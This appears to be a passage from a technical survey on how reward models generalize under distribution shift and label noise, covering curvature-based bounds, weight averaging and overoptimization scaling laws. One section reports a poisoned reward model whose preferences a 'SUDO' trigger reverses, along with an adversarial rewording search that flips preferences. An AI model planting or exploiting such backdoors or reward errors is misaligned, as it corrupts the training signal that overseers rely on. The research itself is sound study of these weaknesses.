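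for some constant c. They also proved a lower bound. For any method of fitting the same labels, there are true parameters for which the expected excess loss is at least tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/(50n). This covers methods designed with full knowledge of the deployment distribution. Up to constants and a logarithm, then, nothing beats the ordinary fit in the worst case, and the developer's main way to reduce the error is to collect different labels. A method can still do better for particular true parameters. For example, a penalty on large weights helps if the true weights are small.

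The upper bound requires the training loss to have a single local minimum and a bounded third derivative. It also requires the gradients and Hessians of a sample to be close to their expected values. The lower bound requires both Fisher matrices to be positive definite, which rules out perfectly flat directions. Earlier theorems often assumed a limit on how much more common a comparison could be in deployment than in training, but neither of these bounds does.

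One of the paper's examples is logistic regression, which is also used to fit a linear reward. The training inputs lie on a sphere of radius √d, and the shift moves all of them by a distance r at right angles to the true weights. This leaves every true choice probability unchanged, but the trace still grows in proportion to d + r² because the fitted weights have some error in the direction of the shift, and the new inputs magnify it. With 4,096 features, a shift of 64 roughly doubles the excess loss, and a shift of 128 multiplies it by about five.

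The theorem guarantees this only for very large samples. For logistic regression, the number of labels n must exceed about d⁴(1 + r⁶). With d = 4,096 features, that is 280 trillion labels even without a shift. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this threshold may be much higher than necessary. For a preference dataset of ordinary size, the formula is therefore a guide to which directions matter, but it comes with no guarantee.

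Ge and colleagues also argue that modern models are so expressive that the assumption of a correct model nearly holds. But this expressiveness undermines their other assumptions, because a network large enough to represent any preference usually has many minima and many flat directions. A small linear model can have a single minimum, but it probably cannot represent people's preferences exactly.

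### The error that more labels cannot remove

If no parameters reproduce people's choices, the best parameters for the training comparisons, θ_S, usually differ from the best ones for deployment, θ_T. Let b = θ_S − θ_T. The expected excess loss then becomes approximately

½ bᵀH_T b + ½ tr(H_T H_S⁻¹ C_S H_S⁻¹) / n.

More labels of the same kind shrink only the part divided by n, not the part with b, which is a bias.

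This bias is large in the earlier response-length example, where the developer compares only the shortest responses with the longest. After 1,000 labels, the variance part predicts an excess loss of about 0.0001 when comparing short and medium responses. The actual excess is 0.11, nearly 900 times higher, because the fitted reward gives both responses the same score, although 73% of annotators prefer the medium one.

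The usual remedy is to weight each training comparison by how much more often it occurs in deployment than in training. Ge and colleagues prove that in some cases with an incorrect model, the weighted fit converges to the model's best parameters for deployment, while the ordinary fit converges to worse ones.

Weighting works only if the training data contain some comparisons of every kind that appears in deployment, so it cannot help if no labels compare short responses with medium ones. Suppose 1% of the labels do, and deployment consists entirely of such pairs. Those labels then get a weight of 100 and all others get zero. With 1,000 labels, the weighted fit uses only ten, and its excess loss is about 1/(2·10) = 0.05, though the approximation is crude for so few labels. With 100,000 labels, its excess loss falls to about 0.0005, while that of the ordinary fit stays near 0.11.

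If the model is correct, weighting wastes information, and Ge and colleagues show that the weighted fit never has a better bound than the ordinary fit. They prove that weighting is optimal only in specially constructed cases. Weighting is hardest to use after a change of language model, because the new language model may give responses that never appeared in the training data, and then no finite weights exist.

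### The Takeuchi criterion

A developer cannot observe the lowest possible deployment loss. The training loss is observable, but it is too optimistic because the developer chose the parameters to make it low. In 1976 Kei Takeuchi derived a correction for this. If the test data come from the training distribution, the expected gap between test loss and training loss is about

tr(H⁻¹C) / n.

*Takeuchi's Information Criteria as a Generalization Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (Naganuma, Suzuki and colleagues, 2026) derives the gap between test and training loss, tr(H⁻¹C)/n, as the sum of two equal parts. Fitting lowers the training loss below its value at θ* by ½tr(H⁻¹C)/n and raises the test loss above its value at θ* by the same amount. The increase in test loss is the shift formula with H_T = H_S.

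If the model is correct, H equals C and the gap is d/n, which gives the older Akaike criterion. Otherwise, tr(H⁻¹C) replaces d as the effective number of parameters. For example, a direction in which the gradient variance is three times the curvature counts as three parameters.

Curvature enters the criterion only through its inverse, so at a given level of noise a sharper minimum has a smaller gap. In practice, though, the noise tends to rise with the curvature. Thomas and colleagues argue that any estimate of the gap from curvature alone must fail in some cases, because curvature does not measure how much the training sample differs from the distribution it came from.

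They tested the criterion on networks small enough to compute both matrices exactly. The networks classified images shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels, and the tests covered five architectures, three datasets and various training settings. The criterion followed the gap closely, while the trace of the Hessian did much worse. In a separate test on photographs of house numbers, they varied the width of a network and the share of random labels, and the criterion did better than a parameter count. However, they computed H and C on test data, so the experiments confirm the formula but don't show that it can predict the gap before testing.

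Most eigenvalues of H were close to zero, so Thomas and colleagues discarded those below a fixed fraction of the largest before inverting the matrix. This is sensible when there is no shift, because errors in a nearly flat direction add almost nothing to the loss. With a shift, it could remove the largest part of the sum. In the two-parameter example, the small training eigenvalue is 1% of the large one, and discarding its direction would lower the estimated excess loss from 0.0025 to 0.0000125, which is 200 times too low.

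Naganuma and colleagues went on to test the criterion on more than 5,000 networks with 12 architectures, including some with over 100 million parameters. For the larger networks they used approximations such as tr(C)/tr(I), which avoids inverting a matrix. These are some of the rank correlations between that approximation and the generalization gap:

| Network | Dataset | Parameters per training example | Rank correlation |
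|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers | Shrunken MNIST digits | 0.09 | −0.46 |
| Three layers | Shrunken MNIST digits | 0.02 | −0.63 |
| Six layers | MNIST digits | 2.5 | 0.88 |
| ResNet-8 | CIFAR-10 photographs | 123 | 0.91 |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 photographs | 3,358 | 0.90 |

Replacing the ratio of traces with the full inverse raised the correlation to 0.53 for the two-layer network but left it at −0.62 for the three-layer one. On the larger tasks, neither the trace of the curvature nor the trace of the noise correlated on its own with the gap.

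Naganuma and colleagues attribute this to the larger networks being close to the neural-tangent-kernel regime. In this regime, a network is so wide that its parameters hardly move during training, and its output changes almost linearly with them. It behaves like a linear model with fixed features, for which the derivation is sound. They acknowledge that the number of parameters per example is only a rough indicator of how close a network is to this regime. A three-layer network with skip connections but no nonlinear units scored 0.93 on the shrunken digits, although it had just 0.02 parameters per example.

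The criterion is best supported when a developer trains only the reward model's last layer, because the model is then exactly linear in its trained parameters. A model with all 7 billion parameters trained on 100,000 comparisons has 70,000 parameters per comparison, but that ratio does not by itself show that the criterion applies. The developer would also have to check how far training had moved the model from its linear approximation. The experiments covered only image classifiers, and none used transformers.

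Even where the criterion works, its value does not depend on the deployment data, because it contains no H_T. In *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) tested a wide range of measures, including Takeuchi's, on image classifiers using corrupted or perturbed test photographs. They found that measures that work on clean images do not reliably work on altered ones.

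They also used each measure to pick one network from each of 26 groups, aiming for the smallest gap between training accuracy and accuracy on the altered images. A score of 0 means always picking the best network, and 1 means always picking the worst. Picking the flattest network scored 0.144, compared with 0.178 for picking the one with the highest accuracy on clean validation images and 0.394 for picking at random. The information criteria, including Takeuchi's, averaged 0.242.

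This is some evidence for flat minima under a mild shift. Nakai and colleagues point out that a small gap does not always mean high accuracy on altered images. But their main analysis kept only networks with a training loss of at most 0.01, which implies fewer than 1.5% training errors, so the gap should mostly reflect accuracy on the altered images. However, the uncertainty intervals for flatness and validation accuracy overlap widely. In one architecture they examined closely, many measures ranked networks that differed in learning rate about as well as chance or worse.

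### Information gained and evidence lost

The determinant of the Hessian appears with opposite signs in two standard Bayesian calculations. One scores a dataset before it is labelled, and the other scores a model after the labels are known.

Suppose a designer's uncertainty about the parameters is roughly normal. Let A₀ be the curvature that comes from prior knowledge and A the total curvature after labelling. The expected information gain from the labels is then

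½ log det A − ½ log det A₀.

The model and prior stay fixed while the set of comparisons varies, so the designer wants a large determinant. This criterion is the Bayesian form of D-optimality.

For model comparison, the labels stay fixed and the model varies. The score is the evidence, the probability that a model gave to the observed labels before fitting, averaged over its prior. MacKay (2003), in *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor*, approximates it near the best fit as

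log evidence ≈ log likelihood of the best fit + log prior density there + (d/2) log 2π − ½ log det A.

Here a large determinant counts against the model. Everything after the likelihood is the logarithm of what MacKay calls the Occam factor, which penalizes models that fit the data only with finely tuned parameters. In one of the chapter's examples, the sequence is −1, 3, 7, 11. The rule "add 4" fits perfectly, and so does a cubic formula with the right fractions as coefficients. But very few of the possible coefficients work, so if the two kinds of rule start out equally plausible, "add 4" ends up about forty million times more probable.

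With one parameter, the Occam factor is the range of values plausible after seeing the labels divided by the range plausible before. If the range shrinks from 10 to 0.1, the factor is 0.01. Its logarithm is −4.6, so the information gain is 4.6 nats (natural-log units). The designer counts these 4.6 nats as the benefit of the labels, but in model comparison they are a penalty for a parameter that needed precise tuning. Another model that fits equally well but shrinks the range only from 10 to 1 has ten times the evidence.

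A slightly better fit can outweigh this. A tenfold advantage in evidence is 2.3 nats, which the sharper model's better fit offsets over 10,000 comparisons if its average training loss is 0.00023 nats lower.

The Occam factor is a better guide than raw curvature because it also depends on the prior. Measuring a weight in different units scales its prior and posterior ranges equally, so their ratio, which is the Occam factor, stays the same. MacKay also shows that the number of bits needed to write down the parameters at the best precision is almost exactly the negative logarithm of this factor. The argument that flat minima need fewer bits is therefore close to the argument from Bayesian evidence.

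Neither calculation includes the deployment curvature. In the two-parameter example, doubling either training eigenvalue adds about 0.35 nats of information and lowers the model's log evidence by about 0.35 nats. But doubling one nearly halves the deployment error, while doubling the other leaves it almost the same. High evidence is a reason to prefer a model for the data at hand, but it does not show that the model will be accurate after a shift.

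### Two kinds of flat direction

The formula divides by the training curvature, so a direction that is flat in training can make the expected error very large, depending on the deployment curvature in the same direction.

Moving the weights in some directions, such as scaling one layer up and the next down to compensate, changes no prediction on any input. Both curvatures are zero in these directions, and errors along them do no harm, so we can leave them out of the sum. A similar ambiguity arises in one of Ge and colleagues' examples, where the outcome depends only on the square of a weighted sum. Reversing the sign of every weight gives the same predictions, so the loss has two equally good minima. They still prove the same error rate as for logistic regression, but only for larger samples.

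A weakly determined direction has low training curvature but a deployment curvature well above zero. Suppose annotators only compared pairs of responses written in the same language. The reward model's weight on "written in French" then cancels out of every comparison, so the training loss is flat in that direction. If a new policy sometimes answers English prompts in French, that weight affects how its responses are ranked. Without a penalty on large weights, the formula gives an infinite expected error.

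With a penalty, training leaves the weight at zero, so the error is a bias equal in size to the true weight. If the true weight is 1 and the deployment curvature is 0.1, the excess loss is about 0.05, which is 20 times the total in the two-parameter example. If people don't care about the language, the true weight is zero and there is no error.

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) found in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* that averaging over all the plausible weights can do worse than ordinary training when the inputs shift. They trace the problem to input features that depend linearly on each other, so the data leave some combinations of weights undetermined. The Bayesian average keeps the full spread of the prior over those combinations, and the arbitrary weights affect the predictions once a shift breaks the dependence. Ordinary training with a penalty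 on the weights sets those combinations to their most likely value under the prior, usually zero. Izmailov and colleagues propose different priors to make the averaging more robust.

The training loss is flat along both kinds of direction, so its Hessian cannot distinguish them. A developer can often tell them apart without new labels, because the Fisher information does not depend on annotators' verdicts and unlabelled pairs from deployment are enough to estimate I_T. For the last layer of a model with 4,096 features, both matrices have about 17 million entries, which a single computer can handle. But if the model is overconfident and greatly exaggerates the reward gaps on the new pairs, s(1 − s) is close to zero, and a dangerous direction can look harmless.

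### Where the quadratic picture fails

The formula treats the loss as quadratic around its minimum, which is accurate only for small errors. Suppose the true reward gap is 4 and the model estimates it as −2, so it prefers the wrong response. The curvature at the true gap is 0.018, so the quadratic approximation gives an excess loss of 0.32. The actual excess is 2.0, about six times as large. The approximation can also be too high. If the true gap is 0 and the model estimates it as 10, the approximation gives an excess loss of 12.5, but the actual excess is 4.3.

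Neural networks also violate the assumption of a bowl-shaped loss in a more fundamental way. *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss* (2025) lists the conditions for a statistical model to be regular, including a single best set of parameters and a positive definite Hessian there. Models that break these conditions are singular, and *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation* (2007) states that almost all learning machines are singular.

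A model with two parameters illustrates the problem. Let the predicted reward gap be a·b·z, where a and b are the parameters and z is a feature difference, and suppose the true gap is always zero. The loss is lowest wherever a = 0 or b = 0, so the minima form a cross instead of a point. At a = 1 and b = 0, the loss curves in one direction and is flat in the other. At the centre of the cross, the whole Hessian is zero, although the loss rises along the diagonals. No normal distribution can describe estimates spread over a cross, so the derivation fails in its first steps.

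Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory replaces the determinant with the learning coefficient, λ, which measures how quickly the set of nearly optimal parameters shrinks as the allowed loss falls. Apart from logarithmic factors, the volume of parameters whose expected loss is within ε of the minimum is proportional to ε^λ. For a quadratic bowl in d dimensions, λ is d/2. For the cross, λ is ½, whereas a bowl with the same two parameters would give 1. *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss* includes a singular model with λ = 3/4, a value that no regular model can have. In singular models, λ depends on the true distribution and the prior as well as on the model.

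The quantity that takes the place of the log evidence is the free energy, which is minus the log evidence. For a large number of examples n, it is approximately

n · (training loss at the best parameters) + λ log n.

*Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) describes this as a far-reaching generalization of the approximation that uses the Hessian's determinant. For a regular model, the penalty becomes (d/2) log n, as in the Bayesian information criterion. The expected excess loss of a Bayesian prediction is about λ/n, which for a regular model is the d/(2n) derived above. A network with billions of parameters can therefore generalize from far fewer examples if its λ is small.

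The theory also has a counterpart to the Takeuchi criterion. *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation* proves that the rise from training error to test error is proportional to the difference between the training error of parameters drawn at random from the Bayesian posterior and the training error of their averaged prediction. A developer can estimate both training errors without knowing λ or the true distribution. Naganuma and colleagues consider a criterion of this kind better justified than Takeuchi's for networks outside the neural-tangent-kernel regime, but they judge that sampling from the posterior takes too much computation for large networks.

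Learning in a singular model can also be abrupt. Suppose a simple solution has λ = 5 and a more complex one has λ = 50 but a loss 0.01 lower. With few labels, the simple solution has lower free energy. The two free energies are equal at about 48,600 labels, and beyond that the posterior moves to the complex solution. Under the quadratic approximation, the estimate approaches the truth smoothly, so the curvature at the simple solution can't be used to predict the jump.

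*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to reinforcement learning. An agent trained to find cheese in a small grid improved in sudden steps while the estimated λ rose. This λ describes the policy objective as a function of the policy's parameters, so the experiment does not show how a reward model's loss behaves.

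The main gap in this theory for a deployed reward model is that λ, like the determinant, describes only the training distribution. A small λ means that a large volume of parameters fits the training comparisons almost equally well. Those parameters might agree on every new response, or they might disagree on exactly the responses that a new policy produces. Ge and colleagues leave to future work the case of covariate shift where the Fisher matrix is not positive definite and the minimum is not unique.

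## Reward models on shifted data and with wrong labels

Researchers have tested trained reward models on unfamiliar text and with deliberately wrong labels, but they rarely measured curvature as well. We therefore have to draw conclusions about curvature mostly from the models' rewards and errors.

### Unfamiliar prompts and responses

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, tested a reward model whose training data included English summaries. They machine-translated the original texts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German, and checked whether the model still ranked each pair of summaries as people had. These are averages over the three languages:

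| Original text (prompt) | Summaries (responses) | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the responses did more harm than translating the prompt. One likely reason is that a reward model compares two responses to the same prompt. If changing the prompt shifts both responses' features by the same amount, the shift cancels out of the feature difference z.

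The model also hardly became less confident when it became less accurate. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 87% on English summaries and 86% on translated ones. At 86% confidence, the curvature weight s(1 − s) is 0.12, but it would be 0.23 if confidence matched accuracy. An estimate of deployment curvature from unlabelled pairs would therefore be about half what it should be.

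LeVine and colleagues then scrambled the text by inserting, deleting or replacing random words. With mild scrambling, accuracy fell faster than confidence. With heavy scrambling, confidence fell too, and the model was better calibrated than on the original text. Translating the summaries had a similar effect to scrambling about 15% of their words. So the model's confidence was most misleading on moderately unfamiliar responses. However, people's original preferences may no longer apply to heavily scrambled text.

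### Rewording that reverses a preference

Newer reward models score much higher on some benchmarks, but their accuracy still varies greatly between datasets. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tested four of them on RewardBench 2, where a model usually has to pick the best of four responses, and on harmlessness pairs from Anthropic-HH. It also measured how often rewording could reverse a model's correct choice.

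| Reward model | RewardBench 2 accuracy | Harmlessness accuracy | Correct choices reversed by rewording | Correct choices reversed by an added phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork (Llama, 8B) | 87.0% | 61.9% | 41.0% | 36.0% |
| Skywork (Qwen, 4B) | 83.0% | 63.8% | 37.8% | 33.1% |
| Beaver (7B) | 27.8% | 53.0% | 53.2% | 76.0% |
| Poisoned (7B) | 41.8% | 73.9% | 30.7% | 26.6% |

Other researchers had sabotaged the most accurate model on the harmlessness pairs by tampering with 10% of its training examples. Adding the word "SUDO" to the prompt reversed 92.5% of its correct choices, a flaw that its accuracy on ordinary pairs would not have revealed.

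The rewording rates in the table show how often a deliberate search could reverse the preference, so ordinary rewording would presumably reverse it less often. At each step, the search found the five words in each response that affected the reward most and had GPT-4o rewrite them without changing the meaning. It stopped when the preference reversed or after 15 rounds. Some reversals may be reasonable. One rewritten reply to a user who drinks heavily begins "Wow, it seems like alcohol is your go-to", which some annotators might like less than the original.

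The search changes the response while the reward model stays fixed, so it explores the reward surface. It shows that small changes in a response can change the reward a great deal, but not whether a flatter training loss would have prevented this.

A developer can sometimes detect such changes. A classifier that used a sparse re-encoding of the Skywork Llama model's internal activity distinguished reworded harmlessness pairs from the originals with 94.6% accuracy, while one that used the raw activity reached 50.9%. But the better classifier was also sensitive to distribution shift, and its accuracy fell to 72.5% when Claude did the rewording instead of GPT-4o.

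### Averaging the weights of several reward models

Training several reward models and averaging their weights is one way to make the result more robust. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, tried this on summaries of Reddit posts. Their method has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a language model on good summaries, saving copies after 8,000, 10,000 and 12,000 steps.
2. Train ten reward models from these copies on the same comparisons, with different data orders and slightly different learning rates and dropout rates. All ten start with the same final layer, fitted beforehand on frozen features.
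3. Rank the ten by accuracy on shifted data and average the weights of the best M.

Averaging the weights produces a single network, so scoring a response takes no more compute than with an ordinary reward model. An ensemble averages the rewards instead, which requires running every member.

Averaging the weights of two neural networks usually produces a useless network, but it works here because the runs share their pretraining and their weights stay close together. Ramé and colleagues found that mixing the weights of two reward models gave a model at least as accurate as the average of the two models' accuracies, weighted in the same proportions. This property, called linear mode connectivity, generally doesn't hold for networks trained from scratch.

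The shifted test set contained 92,000 comparisons between summaries from other language models. Single reward models ranked about 76% of them correctly, and averaging two raised this by less than one percentage point. Averaging two copies from the same training run gave a smaller gain than averaging two from separate runs. The gains from averaging more models are slightly overstated, because Ramé and colleagues used accuracy on this same shifted data to choose which models to average.

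The differences were much larger in policy training. Ramé and colleagues trained policies by reinforcement learning and scored them with a larger reward model that was not used to train them. The score first rose and then collapsed, as in reward overoptimization. With averaged reward models, the collapse came later and the score was higher at the same KL divergence from the starting policy. A policy trained on the average of six reward models won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained on the best single reward model. Averaging ten delayed the collapse further but did not raise the peak.

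They also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 1,000 summaries. Summaries picked by averaged models won up to 92.5% of comparisons against random ones, and no other selection method beat the average of six models.

It is unsurprising that a gain of about a point in accuracy can matter this much, since training a policy favors responses that the reward model overrates. But the judge was the same language model that labelled the training data, so the win rates don't show how people would have judged the summaries. The experiments also covered only one task, and the ensembles had only two members.

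### Flatness or less memorization

Ramé and colleagues note that averaging weights flattens the loss, but they did not measure the curvature of their reward models. In *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022), Ramé and other colleagues had already questioned whether flatness explains why averaging helps on shifted data. They trained networks to recognize objects in clip art, product pictures and photographs, and tested them on artworks. Weight averaging and sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) reduced the trace of the Hessian by similar amounts, but averaging gave higher accuracy on the artworks. Combining the two flattened the loss further but gave lower accuracy than averaging alone.

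This result comes from one image task, and there is also evidence for the opposite view. On the code-summarizing task described earlier, Kaddour and colleagues found that averaging the weights along a SAM run reached a flatter region and scored better than either averaging or SAM alone.

Averaging can also help without changing the curvature. In the earlier formula for a shifted minimum, the spread Σ of the endpoints of different training runs adds ½ tr(ΣH) to the average test loss. If M runs end at independent points around the same centre, averaging them divides this term by M. Separate runs tend to differ most in the directions where the training loss is flattest, so averaging should mainly reduce errors in those directions. It cannot remove errors from wrong labels if every run learns them.

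An ensemble has the same advantage, and it was about as accurate as weight averaging on clean labels. But when Ramé and colleagues swapped 25% of the training labels, the weight-averaged model reproduced fewer of the wrong labels than an ensemble did, by up to about six percentage points, and was slightly more accurate on shifted data.

Both methods still memorized many of the swapped labels. The reward models were about 77% accurate on unseen comparisons from the training distribution, so without memorization they should have agreed with about 23% of the swapped labels. In one pair of runs, the models and their averages agreed with 45% to 49% of them.

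With a linear reward on fixed features, averaging weights and averaging rewards give identical scores, so the difference between the two methods must come from the lower layers. Ramé and colleagues explain it with a simplified two-layer network. The first layer either detects a feature or ignores it, and the second layer gives weight only to detected features. If each run learns a feature with probability p, averaging the rewards of many runs gives the feature a weight proportional to p. Averaging the runs' weights instead makes it proportional to p², because each layer contributes a factor of p.

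Suppose 90% of runs learn a useful feature, and 20% learn a quirk that helps them fit a wrong label. The ensemble gives the useful feature 4.5 times as much weight as the quirk, and weight averaging over many runs gives it about 20 times as much. The expected weight of a feature after weight averaging is p/M + p²(1 − 1/M), where p is the probability that a run learns the feature and M is the number of runs, so averaging six runs would give a ratio of about 12.

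The memorization results fit this explanation, though it assumes that features are independent and either fully learned or not learned at all. Flatness may still contribute, but it isn't needed to explain these experiments. The explanation also implies, as Ramé and colleagues acknowledge, that averaging cannot correct a bias that every run learns, such as favouring summaries of a certain length, because p is then 1.

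### Wrong labels shrink the reward gaps

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) measures how reward models change as more of their labels are wrong. Wu trained 56 reward models on the 160,800 comparisons in Anthropic-HH, swapping up to half the labels. Some used the language model DeBERTa (86 million parameters), and the rest used Gemma-2 (2 billion). Wu trained each model for only one pass through the data, which leaves less opportunity to memorize it.

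With 10% of the labels swapped, the DeBERTa models lost only 0.9 percentage points of accuracy on the correctly labelled test set, and with 30% swapped they were still above 61%. At 50%, where the labels carry no information, accuracy fell to chance. The average reward gap between preferred and rejected responses shrank much sooner. According to Wu's fitted curves, the gap halved with 16% of the labels swapped for DeBERTa and 33% for Gemma.

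An accuracy of 61% is not far below what reward models usually achieve on this dataset. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained ten language models on it, and none scored above 0.74 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Adding four features, such as response length and toxicity, raised the best score to 0.84, so annotator disagreement was not the only thing limiting the scores.

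Under the Bradley–Terry model, randomly swapped labels shrink the reward gaps before they change the ranking. Suppose 88% of people prefer one response, which corresponds to a reward gap of 2. If a random 30% of the labels are swapped, 65% of them still favour that response, but the gap that best fits them falls to 0.63.

| Labels swapped | Reward gap that fits | Curvature weight s(1 − s) | Information per label about the true gap |
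|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| 10% | 1.42 | 0.157 | 0.045 |
| 20% | 0.99 | 0.198 | 0.020 |
| 30% | 0.63 | 0.227 | 0.008 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.250 | 0 |

From the first row to the 30% row, the curvature weight more than doubles, while the information about people's real preference falls to about a thirteenth. The loss still has a precisely determined minimum, but that minimum now reflects the corrupted labels. The last column gives the Fisher information for a developer who knows what share of the labels is wrong and can correct for it. Without knowing that share, a developer would also underestimate the gap, however many labels they collected.

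The calculation agrees fairly well with the DeBERTa result, since a gap of 2 falls by half when about 20% of labels are wrong, but it cannot account for Gemma's 33%. A model whose rewards matched the choice probabilities at every noise level would lose half its average gap by the time 25% of labels were wrong. Gemma's gaps must have been too large on the noisy labels or too small on the clean ones, unless the fitted curve is inaccurate.

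Higher curvature can thus result from bad labels, which could mislead both sides of the debate. A designer who chose the dataset that produced the highest curvature might pick the one with the noisiest labels. If a researcher compared reward models trained on datasets of different quality, the sharper models might be less accurate, and the researcher might blame the sharpness instead of the labels.

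The same wrong labels can make the loss sharper early in training and flatter later, because memorizing a label pushes the predicted probability towards 0 or 1, which flattens the loss. Ramé and colleagues trained each reward model on about 1.28 million comparisons drawn from a dataset of 123,000 posts, so the models probably saw many comparisons repeatedly and had the chance to memorize their labels.

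### Close calls and hidden damage

Random swaps may be milder than real annotation errors. In a separate experiment, Wu asked 50 people to choose between responses and then justify their choice, but sometimes showed them the rejected response instead. They failed to notice the switch in 91% of 200 cases. This suggests that people often hold their preferences weakly, though it does not measure how many labels in a real dataset are wrong.

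Wu therefore also swapped the labels on only the 30% of training pairs with the smallest reward gaps. This nearly destroyed the reward signal in both kinds of model, while swapping the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. A linear reward should show the opposite pattern, because swapping a label changes the loss gradient by the whole feature difference z, and pairs with large reward gaps usually differ more in the direction that determines the reward. The experiment does not show why the networks behaved differently, so it is risky to use the linear formula to predict which labelling errors do the most harm.

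The models relied more on length as the labels got worse. The correlation between a response's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them swapped.

Wu also used reward models trained with different shares of swapped labels to choose the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. A reward model trained on the original labels judged the chosen responses. The gain from selection shrank as the share of swapped labels rose and disappeared at 50%. Yet every corrupted reward model gave its chosen responses higher scores as the number of candidates grew, so its own scores could not be used to detect the problem.

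### Sharpness of the reward model itself

No published study appears to have measured the Hessian of a separately trained reward model's loss and compared it with accuracy on shifted data, or to have tested whether training such a model with SAM makes it more robust to such shifts. The evidence about flat reward models is therefore indirect.

The closest measurement is in *Learning Where It Matters* (2026), which estimated Hessian eigenvalues for language models trained directly on preferences with Direct Preference Optimization, a variant called SimPO, or its own method, GAPO. With GAPO, the largest eigenvalue was 145, which the paper describes as small, and the smallest was −81. The estimates cover only the output layer and use 1,000 training examples, and the paper says they do not establish the robustness of the whole model.

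They also cannot replace measurements on an ordinary reward model. A language model's output layer produces scores that are converted into probabilities for every possible next word, and this conversion allows negative curvature. A reward model's last layer is linear, so each comparison contributes s(1 − s)zzᵀ, which is never negative in any direction.

Work on SAM has the same limitation, since *Flat-RLVR* and Luo and colleagues both apply it to policies, not to separate reward models. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) does study reward models for generated images, but it measures the sharpness of the reward surface rather than the loss surface.

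A direct test could reuse Ramé and colleagues' ten reward models, which were trained on the same comparisons but differed in accuracy on shifted data. One could rescale their rewards to the same standard deviation, compute the last layer's curvature on the training pairs and on the shifted pairs, and check whether tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) predicts the loss on shifted data better than sharpness alone. But the models' accuracies differed by only one or two percentage points, so a convincing test would probably need more reward models or a larger shift.

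## Optimizing a policy against an uncertain reward

During policy training, a reward model's deployment distribution depends on its errors, because the policy learns to produce overrated responses more often. When researchers instead test a reward model on translated text, its errors don't affect which responses it has to score.

Suppose a policy writes several equally good responses to a prompt, and the reward model's errors on them are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation 1. If a developer picks a response without looking at the scores, the average error is zero. But the reward model overrates the highest-scoring of 16 responses by 1.8 points on average, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 by 3.2. Picking the highest-scoring of n responses is called best-of-n sampling, and it is the simplest form of optimization pressure. Its KL divergence from the starting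 policy is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 nats for 16 responses and 5.9 for 1,000.

### How the true reward rises and falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first systematic measurements of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of human annotators. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of them. They then optimized policies against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

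The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell. Let D be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Two formulas fitted the gain in gold reward:

- for best-of-n sampling, D(α − βD)
- for reinforcement learning, D(α − β log D)

Here α describes the early gain and β how quickly the proxy stops being useful. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gain under best-of-n peaks at 1.25 when the divergence is 6.25 nats and returns to zero at 25 nats. Halving β doubles the peak gain and quadruples the divergence at which it occurs. Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trial and error, but they chose the one for best-of-n using samples of up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

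Larger proxies had a smaller β. More labels also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. There was weak evidence that proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons withstood optimization equally well, whether that loss came from a larger network or more data. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping training early, but Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings.

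They tried only two policy sizes, and the gold reward peaked at nearly the same divergence for both. For policies trained directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites a finding that a model with 6.9 billion parameters overoptimizes less than one with 1 billion.

The formulas of 2022 did not explain how the peak depends on the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose an answer. If the true rewards of different responses are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, they prove that the gain from M comparisons and a KL budget of K is at most

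σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all responses that could answer a given prompt. Each comparison in their model is informative only about the two responses in it, so more labels help by giving the policy a larger pool of known responses to choose from. The best of N independent normal rewards grows only as √(log N), which is why the return on labels is so low. The formula also suggests increasing the KL budget in step with log M, or by about 0.7 nats each time the number of labels doubles.

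To test this, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a linear fit in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A linear fit in log M explained 99.0%, and was slightly better than √(log M) when the labels were noisy. In these experiments, then, the peak rises very slowly with more labels, but the results are only weak evidence for the square root.

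### A linear reward with Gaussian features

In Aouad and colleagues' model, a comparison gives no information about responses that nobody compared, so loss curvature has no role. With a linear reward, by contrast, every comparison affects the estimated reward of every response.

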